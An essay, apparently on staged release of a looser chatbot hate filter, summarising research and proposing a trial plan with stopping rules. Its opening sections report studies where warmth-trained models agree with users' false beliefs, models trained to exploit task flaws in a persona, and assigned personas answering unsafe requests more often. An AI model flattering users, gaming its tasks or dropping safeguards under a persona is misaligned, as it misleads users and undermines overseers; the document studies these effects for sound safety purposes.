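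In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on answers rewritten to sound warmer but keep the same content. The models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and they became more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Two models trained to be cold and blunt made about as many errors as before or fewer, so a blunt chatbot may be safer in this respect than a friendly one. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a company that tested only refusals would have missed the problem.

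Training on hostile text seems riskier than training on a blunt style. *SoK (2025)* reports an experiment in which researchers trained two models on online comments and then asked them to write code. Security flaws rose by 34% after training on toxic comments and by 16% after training on harmless ones, so roughly half of the 34% increase came from training on comments at all.

A separate edgy mode might limit the spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model (2026)*, researchers taught models to exploit flaws in their tasks while playing a particular character. The behaviour spread more when they first made that character resemble the model's default personality. For a character called "Competitor", their measure of how confined the behaviour was to the character fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. This suggests that a company should make an edgy mode clearly different from the normal one. However, *Persona-Model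 Collapse in Emergent Misalignment (2026)* proposes that harmful training can also weaken a model's ability to keep its characters apart.

Giving a model a persona can weaken its other safeguards, even without retraining. *Persistent Personas? (2025)* found that models with an assigned persona answered unsafe requests more often than the same models without one, in every category except discrimination. That exception is encouraging for hateful content, but a company that launches a rude persona should still test how it handles requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm.

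On the whole, these experiments support allowing a rude style more than allowing hateful content. None of them tested a large commercial model carefully trained to be provocative but not hateful, so a company would have to check its own model for side effects at each stage.

### Alternatives to staging

A company could publish clear rules and release the looser setting to everyone at once. All users would get the same product, and critics could compare its answers with the rules. OpenAI argues that published rules also constrain a company, because it has to make any change explicit. The history of GPT-2 gives this approach some support, because many academic researchers considered fears of misuse exaggerated and OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the release. But rules only describe the behavior a company wants. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach a model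 something else, and that some unusual cases appear only at scale. Releasing at once is most reasonable for a small change to a cutoff that the operator has tested on past answers and can undo within hours.

Others would refuse to release hateful text at any stage. Even if testers agree to read hateful answers, the people demeaned in them have not consented. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about AI's dangers, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". He meant AI safety in general, but the criticism applies especially well to a bot that insults strangers in public. The benefits are also small, because few people have a good use for new text that sincerely demeans an ethnic group.

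This is a persuasive reason not to make hateful text a goal of any stage, but it doesn't determine the cutoff. No realistic filter is certain to catch all hateful text unless it blocks nearly everything. A company that would never deliberately allow a racist tirade could still sensibly test a looser cutoff to stop blocking history lessons and poems with reclaimed slurs.

A company could also leave edgy text to open-weight models and keep its mass-market product cautious. This spares the company a scandal and prevents a few large firms from deciding what novelists may write. But it does little for people who can't easily switch chatbots, and it moves the risk to models that nobody can recall once they are released.

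### Objections to gradual release

Commercial pressure may determine the pace of a gradual release, regardless of the evidence from each stage. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". If a rival launches a less filtered chatbot, managers may cut a trial short. Publishing the criteria for each stage in advance won't remove this pressure, but it lets outsiders see when a company has given in to it. A company that releases everything at once faces the same pressure and has fewer chances to stop.

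Gradual steps can also shift people's idea of what is normal. If each of five stages increases hateful answers by 20%, and managers compare each stage only with the one before, the total rises by about 150% without any single step looking alarming. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. Minor changes are easier to understand, but they make this drift harder to notice. A company can limit the drift by comparing every stage with the original setting and capping the total increase.

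Brundage worried that OpenAI's account of GPT-2 would place the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, so that the company would keep releasing models until someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that if AI is improving exponentially, a company that reacts only to harm it can already see will react too late. This objection is stronger for dangers such as biological weapons, where one failure could be catastrophic, than for a hate filter that its operator can tighten the next day. But the results of a trial on one model may not apply to a more persuasive successor, so a company should repeat the trial after a major upgrade.

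A release stage without exit criteria may never end, and adults are still waiting for ChatGPT's adult mode. Writers and researchers bear much of the harm from such delays because strict filters interfere with their work. A company could give them access first, but vetting favours people affiliated with a university or publisher. A careful historian's behaviour is also a poor guide to what the public will do, so early access reduces the harm from waiting but doesn't replace a broader trial.

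### What a stage should specify in advance

A defensible stage has a metric, a stopping rule, a deadline and a named decision-maker, all fixed before it begins. This invented plan is for a looser cutoff in private conversations on a service with 100 million conversations a day:

| | Plan |
|---|---|
| Users | 1% of adults, chosen at random and told about the change |
| Purpose | Fewer wrong blocks, measured separately for each group that the answers discuss |
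| Safety metric | Calls for violence against a group, found by a strict guard model and confirmed by people |
| Condition for expanding | At least 5 million conversations with no more than one such incident, and fewer wrong blocks |
| Stopping rule | Return to the old cutoff after a second incident |
| Deadline | After 30 days, expand or return to the old cutoff |
| Decision | A safety panel that the product team can't overrule |

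With one incident in 5 million conversations, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.95 per million, or 95 incidents a day across the whole service. With two incidents the limit would be about 1.26 per million. A company that finds 95 a day unacceptable needs a longer trial or another stage.

The rule is strict enough to reject some acceptable settings. A setting with a true rate of 0.5 incidents per million would fail about 70% of the time, by producing two or more incidents during the trial. At 0.1 per million, it would pass about 91% of the time. Fixing the rule in advance matters because a company that can extend a failed trial, or redefine an incident after seeing the results, can eventually make almost any setting pass.

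If the company has retrained the model as well as changed the cutoff, it also needs to test unrelated behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable? (2026)* found that researchers who had calibrated their method on earlier models could use how often a new model misbehaved within the subject of its training to predict how often it would misbehave outside that subject. A company could use such a prediction to decide which topics to test most heavily, but it should still test them directly, because the method depends on the new training resembling the old.

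Who should decide is harder to quantify. People from many parts of OpenAI approve changes to its Model Spec, which makes it less likely that one team's blind spot goes unnoticed, but they all work for a company that benefits from a launch. The panel that decides on a hate filter should therefore include people from outside the company who belong to groups that hateful text often targets, since they are harmed both when the filter misses hateful text and when it wrongly blocks other text. The panel should also be able to stop a trial when experienced testers think something is wrong, even if every metric looks good.
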